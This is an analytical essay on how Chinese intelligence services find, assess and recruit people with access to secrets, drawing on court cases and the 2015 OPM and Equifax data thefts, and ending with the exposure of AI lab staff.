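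Recruiters usually start by finding people with access to secrets and learning what might persuade them. They then get in touch under a false identity, make a harmless request, pay for it and ask for more. The FBI's June 2026 bulletin *Safeguarding Our Secrets* describes an online version of this sequence, which the agency attributes to China's military intelligence services. The FBI issued the bulletin jointly with the security services of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

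### Finding people with access

In 2018 a Chinese intelligence officer told Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean who had studied for a doctorate in public policy, to set up a fake consulting company and advertise jobs. Yeo gave it the name of a prominent American firm. He later told investigators that he received more than 400 CVs, that by his estimate 90 percent came from US military and government staff with security clearances, and that he passed on the ones he thought the officer would like. The Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, which Yeo agreed was accurate, gives these details. He pleaded guilty in July 2020 to acting as an illegal foreign agent and received 14 months in prison, according to the department's *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*.

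Yeo also searched a professional networking site for people whose job descriptions suggested access to secrets. Once he had contacted a few, the site's software recommended more. He checked the new names almost every day and told investigators that it felt almost like an addiction.

People who answer a job advert tell the recruiter what they do now, what clearance they hold and that they want paid work. OPM's background files are no newer than 2015 and include many people who never had a clearance. Yeo wanted a few Americans willing to write reports for money, and he could find them without stolen data.

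The stolen files would be more useful for finding people who keep quiet about their work. In the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service's *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin*, the agency's head, Andrew Hampton, advises people not to publicize their security clearances. Following that advice makes them harder to find on a networking site, but it can't hide an American whose clearance form was stolen.

### Learning about a candidate

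The case of Ji Chaoqun is the clearest public link between personal data and the choice of possible recruits. Judge Amy St. Eve summarised the trial evidence in *United States v. Ji Chaoqun* (2024), the federal appeals court ruling that upheld his conviction. The MSS began courting Ji at a careers fair in China in January 2013, before he left to study electrical engineering in Chicago. In August 2015 Xu Yanjun, an MSS officer who specialised in stealing aviation secrets, asked him to buy background reports on eight scientists. Ji sent them in an encrypted file with the subject line "Midterm test questions". A few weeks later he bought a report on a ninth person. Xu paid him $1,000.

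The reports came from Intelius, Instant Checkmate and Spokeo, American websites that sell the public background reports, which typically list addresses, phone numbers, likely relatives and court records. In *Criminal Complaint*, FBI agent Andrew McKay (2018) found that Intelius had charged Ji's credit card $277.35 and Spokeo $34.85.

All three companies sold only to customers in the United States. Intelius, for example, blocked visitors from China, and Spokeo accepted only American cards. These rules probably explain why Xu needed Ji to make the purchases. They did not stop the sales, because Ji was in Chicago and had an American card.

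According to McKay, all eight scientists were naturalised US citizens born in Taiwan or China. At least seven worked for, or had recently retired from, defence contractors cleared for classified work. McKay concluded that Xu wanted the details for possible recruitment.

In September 2022 a jury convicted Ji of acting as an unregistered agent of China, conspiring to do so, and lying to the US Army, whose reserves he had joined. The judge sentenced him to eight years, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Sentenced to Eight Years for Acting within the United States*. St. Eve called his purchases "technically legal". His crime was acting for the MSS without notifying the attorney general, so someone who wasn't working for the MSS could lawfully have bought the same reports. President Biden later granted Ji and Xu clemency to secure the release of Americans held in China, according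 to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*.

Xu already had the scientists' names when he contacted Ji, but the reports could have helped him decide which of them to approach and how to reach them. St. Eve's summary of the evidence does not mention an approach to any of the nine, so it is unclear what use Xu made of the reports.

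Ji made the first purchases on 30 August 2015. The next day the Los Angeles Times reported that the MSS was combining OPM's clearance files with other stolen data. If the MSS did have those files, Xu may still have needed commercial data because his provincial department in Jiangsu had no access to them, because the scientists were not in them (not everyone at a cleared contractor holds a clearance), or because he wanted newer addresses. The purchases at least show that an MSS officer still had a use for commercial data about a year after the theft of the background files.

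These cases show little about how freely Chinese agencies share information. Yeo sometimes received exactly the same assignment from all his contacts, and guessed that a central authority in Beijing was sending out the questions. But agencies can work from the same list of questions without sharing their files.

Yeo's handlers also wanted him to find out things that records show poorly or not at all.

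| What they told Yeo to find out | What stolen or purchased records might show |
|---|---|
| Whether the person was unhappy at work | Very little, though poor ratings in OPM's personnel records might be a hint |
| Whether they had money trouble | Debts on a clearance form or missed payments in a credit file, if recent enough |
| Whether they had children to support | Children listed on a clearance form, but not what they cost |
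| Whether they got on well with Yeo | Nothing |

Yeo's recruits told him much of this themselves. A civilian who worked on the Air Force's F-35B programme said he was in financial trouble. A State Department employee said the same, and that he was unhappy in his job. An Army officer at the Pentagon said his tours in Afghanistan had traumatised him. A recruiter who listened well and had a plausible job offer could learn more this way than from a stolen ten-year-old questionnaire, and the information was current.

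### First contact

In February 2017 a recruiter for the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences wrote on LinkedIn to Kevin Mallory, who had worked for the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. Prosecutors consider this think tank a cover for Chinese espionage, according to NDTV's *Kevin Mallory was convicted of conspiring to sell secrets to a Chinese spy*. Mallory's consulting firm was doing badly, and prosecutors said he might lose his $900,000 house. That March and April he travelled to Shanghai to meet a man who called himself Michael Yang and claimed to work for a think tank. Mallory judged that Yang was an intelligence officer, according to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*, and later sent him classified documents.

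The recruiter could not have learned of Mallory's financial troubles in 2017 from either the OPM or the Equifax theft. Mallory's clearance had ended in 2012, OPM had expelled the intruders by April 2015, and the Equifax theft began about three months after the LinkedIn message. OPM's files could at most have confirmed that he once had access to secrets. The recruiter may have had another source, or may have known nothing about Mallory's finances and contacted him because he was a former intelligence officer working for himself. Sending messages costs almost nothing, so a recruiter can write to many people and see who answers.

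Xu chose a more flattering pretext for an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati, who received an invitation in March 2017 to speak at a Chinese university. The engineer went two months later, and Xu and others paid his expenses and a stipend, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*. McKay's affidavit describes what appears to be the same engineer and notes that he had no security clearance, which made him less likely to be in OPM's background files. Inviting him required knowing only his employer and field, which engineers often publish themselves.

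Universities and consultancies send genuine invitations of this kind every day, so a recipient has to look at the details. *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes an approach to ICIJ's own reporters. A man calling himself William Harrison, who claimed to write for a firm in Singapore, offered them $300 for articles but did not name a topic. When he moved the conversation to WhatsApp, his contact details showed a Hong Kong phone number and a different, Chinese name.

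The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* lists other warning signs. The recruiter may look too young for a senior job title, and the company may have little history, no street address and a website with broken links. The advert may offer an "expert" position that requires hardly any experience, or promise higher pay for "non-public information". The offer of higher pay for such information is a stronger sign than broken links, because honest small firms also have broken links but have no reason to pay extra for information their client is not supposed to have.

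### Larger requests and payment

A recruit's first task is usually a trial report on something like trade or relations with China. The recruiter then says the client needs more privileged information, and often suggests moving to an encrypted messaging app. The New Zealand Security Intelligence Service (NZSIS) says that by the time people realise who they are dealing with, they have often shared things they otherwise would not have.

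Yeo's Army officer followed part of this path. Yeo told him that the clients were in Korea and other Asian countries. The officer wrote a report on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China, and Yeo paid at least $2,000 into the officer's wife's bank account. A Chinese intelligence officer then told Yeo to get classified information from the Army officer and offered Yeo more money if he could make the man a permanent source. Yeo flew to the United States in November 2019 to ask the Army officer for classified information, and planned to admit that he worked for China. Law enforcement officers stopped Yeo at the airport before he could ask, and later arrested him.

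Xu's requests grew too. In January 2018 he asked the GE engineer for system specifications and details of the design process. The next month he asked for a list of the files on the engineer's work computer. By then, without Xu's knowledge, the FBI had taken over the engineer's side of the correspondence. Belgian police arrested Xu that April, when he arrived for a meeting carrying cash and photographs of the engineer. A jury in Cincinnati convicted him in November 2021, and the judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

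Personal records help little at this stage, because the recruiter and recruit are already in touch. The recruiter may also have acquired a secret that stolen records could not have revealed. The State Department employee, who wrote Yeo a report about a cabinet member for $1,000 or $2,000, worried that his employer would find out and he would lose his pension. The agreed facts do not include a threat from Yeo to expose him, but his fear shows how a small paid report can become material for blackmail, even against someone who had nothing to hide before.

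The FBI puts the usual payment at a few hundred to several thousand dollars per report. The money often comes from the account of someone the recruit has never dealt with, which is another warning sign. Recruits can face long prison sentences for small sums. Jinchao Wei, a US Navy sailor, received 200 months in prison after a jury convicted him of espionage. Prosecutors had accused him of selling defence information to a Chinese intelligence officer for $12,000, according to the Justice Department's *Former U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to 200 Months for Spying for China*. Mallory received 20 years. He had prepared at least five classified documents for Yang and sent at least two. One of the documents he prepared could identify people who had secretly helped the United States.

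Saudi Arabia paid far more for an insider at Twitter. In 2022 a jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former employee, of spying for the kingdom, and he was sentenced to 42 months in prison. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users linked to the kingdom's critics in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Mint, on espionage warnings to AI company staff. For the Saudis, personal data was the goal of the recruitment. A government interested in a handful of critics would not need to steal the whole database, because an insider can look up a few accounts and report what is in them today.

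### The fake consultancies

In early 2025 the Trump administration was planning mass layoffs of federal employees. *US intel shows Russia and China are attempting to recruit disgruntled federal employees*, a CNN report by Bertrand, Lillis and Cohen, cited four unnamed people familiar with recent intelligence. The four said Russia, China and other adversaries had told their intelligence services to step up recruitment of national security staff who had lost their jobs or feared they would. Two of them also said at least two countries had already set up recruitment websites.

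Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, identified a network of fake consultancies and headhunting firms that advertised jobs to former government employees and AI researchers. The Hungarian news site 444 summarised a Reuters investigation of the network. The firms shared websites and other digital links, including with an internet company called Smiao Intelligence. Attempts to trace them led to false addresses, dead phone numbers and deleted adverts.

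Reuters could not establish whether the firms had ties to the Chinese government or whether they had recruited anyone. The Chinese embassy denied involvement. The shared websites are good evidence that the firms belonged to one network, but they don't identify who was behind it. Three intelligence analysts told Reuters that the network was a good example of how foreign-linked organisations try to gather information from dismissed staff. They based this judgment on its resemblance to known methods. A criminal collecting CVs for identity fraud might also use false addresses, although that would not explain the interest in AI researchers.

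On 10 June 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that the FBI had seized 13 websites it linked to suspected Chinese agents. The campaign allegedly began in November 2023, and prosecutors said fake consulting companies had persuaded US officials to sell sensitive information, according to Defense One's *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say* (2026). If prosecutors are right, these companies did recruit people, which Reuters could not show for the network it examined in 2025.

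Recruiters can use personal data to hide who they are as well as to choose targets. According to FDD (2026), the FBI's affidavit describes how the people behind the websites used aliases, invented characters and the stolen identities of real people. SecurityWeek reported that some of the photographs were AI-generated. A recruiter who uses a real person's name can offer a background that a cautious applicant can look up and confirm. Canada advises that fake profile pictures often show up in a reverse image search. That check works for copied photographs, but a newly generated face may have no earlier copy to find.

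No jury has yet heard the evidence about the websites. To seize them, the FBI only had to show a judge probable cause, the same low standard that a grand jury applies. The people behind the websites denied that any foreign government was involved, according to Help Net Security's *FBI seizes 13 websites linked to alleged Chinese intelligence-gathering effort*. Beijing has repeatedly called such claims "pure fabrication and malicious slander", according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026). Such general denials carry little weight, because China used similar words about the case against Xu and a jury accepted that case.

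### Why people agreed

Money plays a part in all these recruitments but is rarely the only factor. Mallory faced losing his house, and two of Yeo's three recruits told him they had financial trouble. One of those two was also unhappy at work. Holden Triplett, a former counterintelligence director at the National Security Council, told CNN that employees who feel mistreated "have historically been much more likely to disclose sensitive information".

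Besides his pay, Ji seems to have been motivated by an ambition that a credit file could not have revealed. He told an acquaintance that he was "undercover at the Department of Defense", which the acquaintance remembered as his ambition in high school. He had joined the Army reserves without instructions from the MSS. He also told an undercover FBI agent that he planned to get US citizenship and then look for top-secret work at the CIA, the FBI or NASA.

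None of these convictions involved blackmail, which is consistent with Knake's view that blackmail rarely produces spies. But court records cover only the people whom investigators caught and prosecutors chose to charge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 people spy for money and 20 under threat. If investigators catch half of the paid spies but only one in ten of the threatened ones, court records will include 40 paid spies and 2 threatened ones. Coercion would then appear to account for about 5 percent of cases when the true share is 20 percent.

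Convictions could plausibly undercount people who spied under threat. Investigators look for unexplained money in bank records, but someone who spies to protect a parent may receive none. People under threat may also go to the authorities before doing much harm, in which case there is no public trial. On the other hand, frightened, unwilling spies may make more mistakes than greedy ones and so be easier to catch. Conviction counts therefore can't establish how often foreign services use threats, and they are even less useful for estimating how often people refuse to give in to them.

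### Blackmail and threats to relatives

Blackmail loses most of its force once the secret is out, but pressure through relatives does not depend on a secret. If an employee's mother lives in Shanghai, the Chinese police can visit her even after the employee has told their employer, their spouse and the FBI that she lives there. Telling the employer may still bring help.

Blackmail and threats against relatives also require different data. A blackmailer needs something shameful that is still secret, and what a clearance form records may have stopped being either years ago. To threaten a relative, a government needs to know who the relative is and where to find them. The clearance form supplies both, and the Chinese government can check its household records for anyone who has moved. It also needs power over the relative, which it has in China but mostly lacks elsewhere.

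In McKay's experience, Chinese intelligence services concentrate on ethnic Chinese mainly because of shared culture and language. Xu's list of scientists supports this explanation. All eight people in Ji's first batch came from China or Taiwan, and the Taiwanese-born scientists would have been harder to pressure through relatives, since any family they had left in Taiwan would be beyond Beijing's direct reach. Recruiters who rely on shared background may also overestimate how willing someone is to help, and their focus on it exposes many loyal people to suspicion merely because of where they were born.

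Ji argued that no Chinese person could reasonably refuse to cooperate with the MSS, so the court should exclude what he had told an undercover FBI agent posing as an MSS officer. The trial judge found that Ji had seemed composed and eager to share information, and had gone with the agent to a hotel three times. St. Eve agreed that his statements were voluntary. The trial judge had also refused to let Donald Clarke, a professor, testify about the Chinese state's control over its citizens, partly because Ji had never claimed coercion as a defence. The ruling covers only Ji's interviews and does not settle how much pressure the MSS puts on other people.

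The reported attempts to recruit Chinese American translators during family visits come closer to pressure through relatives. But Foreign Policy's unnamed officials did not describe a specific threat to anyone's family, and no court has examined their accounts. The Canadian government warns that foreign services also try to recruit the friends and relatives of people in sensitive jobs. A brother who accepts $500 for a report on his sister's industry may not know that the recruiter is interested in her.

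## What the skeptics doubted, and how each doubt has held up

Skeptics questioned the alarm over the OPM theft within days of the first announcement, on 4 June 2015. Some doubted that China was behind it, and others doubted that anyone could do much harm with the files. After eleven years there is enough evidence to grade most of these doubts, and the alarms of 2015 can be graded the same way. A claim is refuted if good evidence contradicts it, and weakened if later evidence makes it less likely. It is intact if people had a fair chance of seeing evidence against it and none has turned up. It is untestable if the public record would look the same whether or not it were true.

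### Whether China did it

Robert Knake doubted China's guilt as soon as the Washington Post reported it. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer’s Handbook*, he said the culprit might be a criminal group, and complained that after every big hack people assume the worst and lose sight of what they know. In a post for the Council on Foreign Relations, he recalled that the NSA had flatly denied an earlier story that it had spent two years exploiting Heartbleed, a software flaw. He expected nobody in Washington to defend China in the same way, so a false accusation might go uncorrected.

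Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA, also leaned towards blaming criminals. He could think of only one reason for China to want the data and "a whole bunch of reasons" for a criminal group to want it, Groll (2015) reported. A specialist at the security company Symantec told Groll that stolen records sold for 10 cents to $40 each. Even at 10 cents each, records on 22.1 million people would have been worth about $2.2 million, though a sale that large would probably have pushed the price down.

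If criminals took the files, some of the records should have appeared on criminal markets or in fraud cases by now, but nobody has publicly shown that any did. Meanwhile, the evidence against China has grown. On the day OPM announced the loss of the background files, CrowdStrike linked the malware and web addresses to hackers affiliated with the Chinese government, according to The Daily Beast's *Security Firm*. The company did not accuse the government itself.

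Clapper told the House in September 2015 that attribution involves separate judgments about where an attack came from, who was at the keyboard and who gave the order. The agencies had "differing degrees of confidence" about each, according to the transcript in emptywheel's *What If the Intelligence Community Is Looking for the Wrong Malicious Use* (2015). At a Senate hearing later that month, he gave this as his reason for not making a definite statement, according to a news report quoted in TaoSecurity's *Attribution* (2015). By 2020, Barr was willing to name China.

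In December 2015, Chinese officials at talks in Washington also blamed the OPM hack on ordinary criminals acting without state approval, Fortune (2015) reported. The officials gave no motive and did not say whether the attack came from China.

Knake's doubt that China was behind the OPM theft is badly weakened. Refuting it would take something like the indictment in the Equifax case, but also tested at trial, and the public evidence is still thinnest on who ordered the theft. In a piece he wrote soon afterward, quoted in Outside the Beltway's *Was China OPM Hack Fair Game?*, Knake argued that, "assuming" China did it, its spies had done exactly what the United States should expect of them.

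### Knake on the damage

At first Knake also thought that the thieves had taken little of value to a spy. In *Placing the Office of Personnel Management Hack in Perspective*, he called himself "a bit blasé" because OPM had reported the loss only of names, Social Security numbers, addresses and some job records. He said the theft of SF-86 forms would change his view, and he was "fully confident" that OPM would announce it if investigators found that the forms were gone. OPM did so on 9 July 2015, which showed that his first estimate was wrong.

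Knake's later post on the damage holds up better because he considered the worse case. The official count was still 4.2 million people, but news reports had already put it as high as 18 million and said the clearance forms were stolen too. He gave five reasons to think the country could manage even that loss.

Knake's first argument was that the United States had discovered the theft. A secret loss might have puzzled American officials for years, he wrote, but "because we know what they took we can mitigate the losses". The agencies did respond, for example by warning likely targets. But they knew less about the loss than Knake assumed, and in September Clapper still could not say exactly whose records were gone. Knake also accepted that mitigation might keep many CIA officers at desks for the rest of their careers, which another analyst could reasonably count as damage. These problems weaken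 his argument, but he was still right that a discovered theft does less harm than an undiscovered one.

He also argued that the CIA should never have let its officers' cover depend on OPM's files. Public evidence that a missing OPM record had exposed an officer would refute him. The reported exposures in Africa and Europe come closest to such evidence, but most seem to predate the known theft of the files. The disputed withdrawal from Beijing would show only that the CIA was less sure of its officers' cover than Knake was. Outsiders can't test this doubt because the CIA would not disclose how well its cover arrangements worked.

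Knake's third and fourth points concerned passwords and email. Someone with an SF-86 could answer many of the personal questions that websites ask before resetting a password. The same details could make a spearphishing email, which is written to trick a particular person into opening malware or giving away a login, more convincing. Knake replied that password resets were already weak, and that hackers could find enough for a good spearphishing email on LinkedIn and Facebook. He wrote that the stolen data would "at most" make a bad problem worse.

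Knake's point about email has held up. A spearphishing campaign that relied on details found only in the clearance files would count against it, but none has become public. The recruitment of Kevin Mallory, the former CIA officer whom a Chinese recruiter contacted over LinkedIn, is a different kind of approach but supports the same reasoning. Mallory had more than 500 connections on the site, according to Nextgov's *China’s Spies Are on the Offensive* (2019), and a stranger could write to him without stealing anything. Knake's claim was easy to defend, though, because saying the data would make things worse "at most" leaves room for a good deal of harm.

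Finally, he argued that blackmail is rare and that the clearance process makes it less effective. He knew of one American case since the Second World War in which blackmail had produced a spy, that of Clayton Lonetree, a Marine at the embassy in Moscow who fell for a woman working for the KGB, the Soviet security service. The Marine commandant thought the damage Lonetree did was "minimal". Other well-known leakers and spies had acted out of political belief or for money. Mallory, who was $230,000 in debt, fits that pattern.

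One commenter on a security blog pointed out a flaw in the argument that nobody can threaten to tell the government what it already knows. Intruders who could edit the files might delete an embarrassing admission, then threaten to reveal it. But there is no sign that anyone edited the files. The clearance process is also less strict than Knake believed, so the stolen files probably include more usable secrets than he thought. Still, no case of a spy blackmailed with OPM data has come to light, so his doubt about blackmail has held up, though not conclusively, because prosecutions would miss some cases.

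### Clapper and Fabius Maximus on the missing results

In September 2015, about fourteen months after X2 began copying the background files, Clapper told the House panel, "Thus far we haven't seen any evidence of their usage of that data." He said the agencies had only speculated about how someone could use it.

Clapper's statement would have been false if the agencies already knew of any use of the OPM data. It does not contradict Evanina's "Absolutely" of ten days earlier, because Evanina was not speaking only of OPM. It is harder to reconcile with the claim by unnamed officials that the MSS was already combining OPM's files with other data, unless Clapper counted only an action against a person as use.

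Clapper's statement is a weaker guide to what happened because former officials later told Foreign Policy that OPM data had probably helped Chinese intelligence. Outsiders cannot check whether it accurately described what the agencies had seen by that September. He also told the panel that leaks and better foreign defences had "cost us some technical accesses", so the agencies had fewer sources than before when they looked for signs that the stolen data was being used.

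In February 2016 Fabius Maximus, a blog on American politics and security, compared the predictions of 2015 with what had happened and put the visible results at "zero". The post argued that most of the stolen data was of the same kind that thieves had taken from banks and shops hundreds of times, with little effect overall. It added that the employer already knew the embarrassing parts, and that the information was losing value as people moved, changed jobs and let their secrets out.

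The figure of "zero" was already too low, because the press had by then reported on the compromised network of technical helpers and the officers withdrawn from Beijing. A reader may give those anonymous accounts little weight, but they were public. The larger claim, that the predicted catastrophe had not arrived, still holds ten years later. The blog's argument about decay does not apply to fingerprints or siblings' names. The blog also predicted that Americans would forget the affair within several years, but former intelligence chiefs were still bringing it up in 2026.

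Counting visible cases is a good way to test a prediction of mass fraud, because victims would notice the fraud. The same method works badly for a prediction that China would identify undercover officers, because neither government would want to publish the results.

### Lindsay and the trouble with stolen data

Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, is the skeptic whom readers most easily misapply to the OPM theft. In *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat* (Lindsay, 2015), he argued that information overload and rivalry between agencies made it hard for China to use what it stole. He published the brief in May 2015, before OPM announced the theft. He wrote that China struggled to gain a competitive advantage even from foreign data it had obtained legally, "let alone make sense of petabytes of stolen data". That sentence is about industry, and his example of something especially hard to absorb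 is the technology of advanced fighter aircraft.

In *Article Review 38* (2015), Xiaoyu Pu also reads Lindsay as arguing that copying American technology will not make China a technological power. The stretching of Lindsay's argument began within two weeks of the OPM announcement, when *Cybersecurity and US-China International Relations* (2015), a post on the blog American Power, recommended his longer article "in light of the supposedly catastrophic OPM hack".

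A stolen clearance form is easier to use than a stolen jet engine design, because an analyst only has to read the form. Engineers who steal the design still have to learn how to make the alloys and run the factory, and much of that knowledge is never written down.

Economists have since tested the industrial side of the argument. In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2026) collected 164 publicly known cases of economic espionage against American companies, 80 percent of which benefited China. They compared companies that lost secrets with companies where the attempt failed, for example because police arrested an employee before he could hand over the files. Revenue and research spending fell by about 40 percent within five years at the companies that lost secrets, with no similar drop at the others.

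American exports in the affected industries also fell by about 40 percent over ten years. But Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that Chinese exporters gained market share. They treat the export results as less certain, partly because Chinese exports also rose in industries where the spying had failed. Chinese firms might also have used the secrets to win customers at home, which export data might not show.

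Lindsay's claim that China struggles to absorb industrial secrets still holds, but his reassurance that espionage would cost American companies little now has less support. Neither conclusion applies to the OPM files. Kao and Tadepalli excluded thefts of customer data alone, because such data is not central to a company's advantage over its competitors.

One could still apply Lindsay's reasoning about overload and rival agencies to personal records, but that argument would need its own evidence. The little evidence there is on China's capacity to sift such files comes mostly from unnamed officials. Bulk data can also be valuable even if no one finds a particular secret in it. A later War on the Rocks article argues that China can use large collections to map relationships and weak points, and that Chinese law requires companies to help.

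In *Correspondence* (Brenner and Lindsay, 2015), Joel Brenner objected that Lindsay had ignored conflicts below the threshold of war. The OPM theft is a good example, because it mattered even though it did not threaten the "digital Pearl Harbor" that Lindsay thought unlikely.

### The alarms: altered records and mass blackmail

Some of the people who took the theft most seriously feared that the intruders had changed the files. The security writer Bruce Schneier asked about this in *Office of Personnel Management Data Hack* (Schneier on Security, 2015), but doubted that they could add someone with a clearance to the files. A reader answered that they wouldn't need to, because a spy could apply in the ordinary way, fail, and have an accomplice change the result to a pass. Others thought that backups would reveal the change, or that colleagues would notice a clerk who suddenly had access to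 everything.

In August 2015, Evanina told the Washington Post that the government was also concerned about "the destruction of data versus the theft of data" (quoted in emptywheel's *The Questions the NCSC Doesn’t Want to Answer*, 2015). Destroyed or altered records could make it hard for honest employees to get or keep a clearance.

No mismatch between OPM's live records and its backups has surfaced, nor has a clearance holder whom nobody remembered investigating. Either would have confirmed the fear that the intruders had altered clearance records. Clapper told the House that they had not destroyed or manipulated anything and that the data was "simply stolen". OPM's logs are too poor to rule out tampering, but the fear is much weaker now because agencies have had eleven years of further checks in which to notice a false clearance.

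John Robb, who writes the blog Global Guerrillas, predicted coercion on a huge scale. In a June 2015 post quoted by Fabius Maximus, he imagined software using the files to threaten thousands of officials at once. A missile officer, for example, might get a call about his family and be told to stand down. Robb thought Americans would not understand the damage until they lost "the next big conflict".

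Nothing like Robb's scenario has happened, which weakens the peacetime version of the alarm. The wartime version remains untested because the United States and China have not fought a war. Language models would now make the threatening messages easier to write than in 2015, but they would do less to make the threats credible, since that depends on whether someone can reach the family. Fabius Maximus also pointed out that a state can identify most people in key positions without OPM's files, so the stolen files matter less to the scenario than Robb suggested.

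### The alarms: fingerprints and identity fraud

No public case shows a government using the stolen fingerprints to unmask someone travelling under a false name. In November 2018, Fruhlinger wrote in *The OPM hack explained* that the consequences of the whole theft, including the fingerprints, were still not entirely clear, and that remains true of the fingerprints.

The warning that stolen fingerprints could expose officers travelling under false names cannot be tested. A government that caught an officer this way would want to hide the method so it could keep using it, and the officer's own agency might not learn what had gone wrong. The danger also lasts for decades, because someone who gave fingerprints at 25 in 2014 could still be travelling under a false name in 2045.

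Identity fraud against OPM breach victims seemed to have been confirmed in June 2018, when federal prosecutors in Virginia announced that Kariva Cross, a Maryland woman, had pleaded guilty to a scheme that used their stolen identities to get loans from Langley Federal Credit Union. FEDweek noted that some publications treated this as the first evidence of misuse. The announcement also undercut earlier assurances that OPM's victims need not worry about false loans, according to Nextgov's *DOJ Admits Error Linking ID Theft Case to OPM Breach* (2018).

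The blog post *Hackers stole feds information four years ago* (2018) reviewed the court papers and found no hard evidence linking the fraud to the OPM breach. The closest was one sentence in which investigators stated that many of the fraud victims had also been victims of the breach and lived in Colorado.

Three days after the announcement, prosecutors added a correction above the original text of the Justice Department's *Woman Pleads Guilty to Bank Fraud Conspiracy and ID Theft* (2018). They now wrote only that numerous victims had identified themselves as victims of the OPM breach, and that the source of the data was still under investigation. In a July letter reported in CyberScoop's *DOJ regrets the error on OPM-linked fraud case* (2018), Assistant Attorney General Stephen Boyd apologised to Senator Mark Warner for implying "a premature conclusion". He wrote that the victims had employment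 and location in common, so the data might have come from another source they shared.

It is easy to mistake a chance overlap with OPM's victims for evidence that a thief used OPM data. A thief who robbed 100 American adults at random would hit eight or nine OPM victims on average. If all 100 worked for the same federal agency, nearly all of them might be OPM victims, even if the thief got their details elsewhere.

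People can also blame the breach for debts they ran up themselves. Ronda Young, a former employee of US Customs and Border Protection, admitted in 2019 that she had done this to escape about $34,664 in real debts before a background check, according to the Justice Department's *Former CBP Employee Pleads Guilty to Using OPM Data Breach* (2019). Two plaintiffs in the lawsuits over the breach reported out-of-pocket costs from identity theft, and in 2017 a federal court accepted that this gave them standing, meaning enough of a personal injury to sue, according to the privacy group EPIC. But the court decided only that they could sue, not that thieves had used OPM's data. The case for the fraud alarm is now weaker, though it could recover if the investigation that Boyd described traced the Virginia data to OPM.

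### How much silence proves

These verdicts all depend on how likely it is that misuse of the files would become public. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that China has used them against individuals, and a 30 percent chance that such use would have come to light. Out of 200 possible histories, China would have used the files in 100, and the public would know about it in 30 of those. If the public has heard nothing, those 30 are ruled out, which leaves 70 histories with use and 100 without. The absence of public reports therefore lowers the probability of use only modestly, from 50 percent to about 41 percent (70 out of 170).

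The result depends heavily on the 30 percent, which is a guess. The table starts from even odds each time.

| Chance that real use would become public | Probability of use after silence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 49% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 9% |

Fraud belongs near the bottom of the table, because victims complain and prosecutors announce their cases. Misuse of fingerprints belongs near the top.

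The number of targets also matters. If each person a blackmailer threatens has a 1 percent chance of going public, the chance that at least one does is about 18 percent with 20 targets, and it is almost certain with 1,000. Silence is therefore strong evidence against the mass coercion that Robb predicted, but weak evidence against a few careful approaches.

Eleven years of silence are not necessarily much stronger evidence against use than one year, because the years are not independent. Whatever kept a case secret in 2016, such as a classified file or a frightened source, probably kept it secret in 2017 too. If each year instead brought an independent 30 percent chance of discovering any use, ten silent years would reduce the probability of use from 50 percent to about 3 percent.

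There are anonymous reports of intelligence officers being exposed, but many of them have dates that fit poorly with the OPM theft. Those reports have to be judged on their merits, which can't be done with this arithmetic.

Silence about whether the stolen data has been used is not in itself evidence that it has, though some people treat secrecy as a sign of harm. When Clapper reported no evidence of use, emptywheel noted a common reply, that China was waiting and would use the data when it was ready. This could be true, but silence would raise the probability of use only if officials were more likely to speak up when nothing had happened. Even if use would never become public, someone who started with an estimate of 50 percent should stay at 50 percent. The reply also gets harder to believe as the files age, since a service that waits too long is left with old addresses and retired employees.

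The government's public silence about who robbed OPM did not mean it had no case. In July 2015 Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, declined to name the culprit but said "we have a pretty good case as to who's responsible", according to GBH's *In Data Breach, Reluctance to Point the Finger at China* (2015). Two weeks later the Washington Post reported that the Obama administration had decided against blaming China publicly, partly because it did not want to reveal its evidence. *U.S. decides against publicly blaming China for OPM hack* (Dissent, 2015) reproduces the opening of that story.

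A lack of reported cases is also weaker evidence that the files went unused if investigators are watching the wrong people. The same 2015 emptywheel post raised the possibility, which it treated as remote, that another capable state had taken the files. American agencies looking for Chinese use would then concentrate on employees of Chinese descent or those posted to China, and might miss an approach to someone else. This problem exists in a milder form even if China is guilty, because a Chinese officer could use the files to approach an employee who has no connection with China.

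## What AI lab staff are exposed to

The OPM and Equifax files are a poor source of information about the people who build AI models, because the files are old and many of these people are young. A researcher who is 28 in late 2026 was 15 or 16 when intruders copied OPM's background files and 18 or 19 at the time of the Equifax theft. She may have had a student loan or a first credit card by then, but she is very unlikely to have held a security clearance.

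### Who is in the old files

The Equifax theft covered just under 60% of the roughly 250 million adults in the United States at the time. OPM's background files covered far fewer people, but in much more depth.

| Staff | OPM files | Equifax data |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials, soldiers and cleared contractors whom the government investigated between 2000 and mid-2014 | Very probably a background file | More likely than not |
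| Others who were adults in the United States by 2017 | Nothing, unless a clearance applicant named them | More likely than not |
| Children and siblings of clearance applicants | Birth date, citizenship and address at the time | Depends on their age in 2017 |
| Americans now under 27 | Nothing, unless a relative named them | Very little, since they were minors |
| Staff who first came to the country after mid-2017 | Nothing, unless an applicant named them | Almost certainly nothing |

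Former officials are the most exposed lab staff, and a secret that the clearance process had made harmless can be used against them again once they move to a lab. Suppose an Army analyst admitted on her clearance form in 2010 that she had used cocaine, and got her clearance anyway. If she now works at an AI company, her employer has probably never seen the form, so a blackmailer with a copy could threaten to send it to them. The company might not care about drug use that long ago, but she may not be sure of that.

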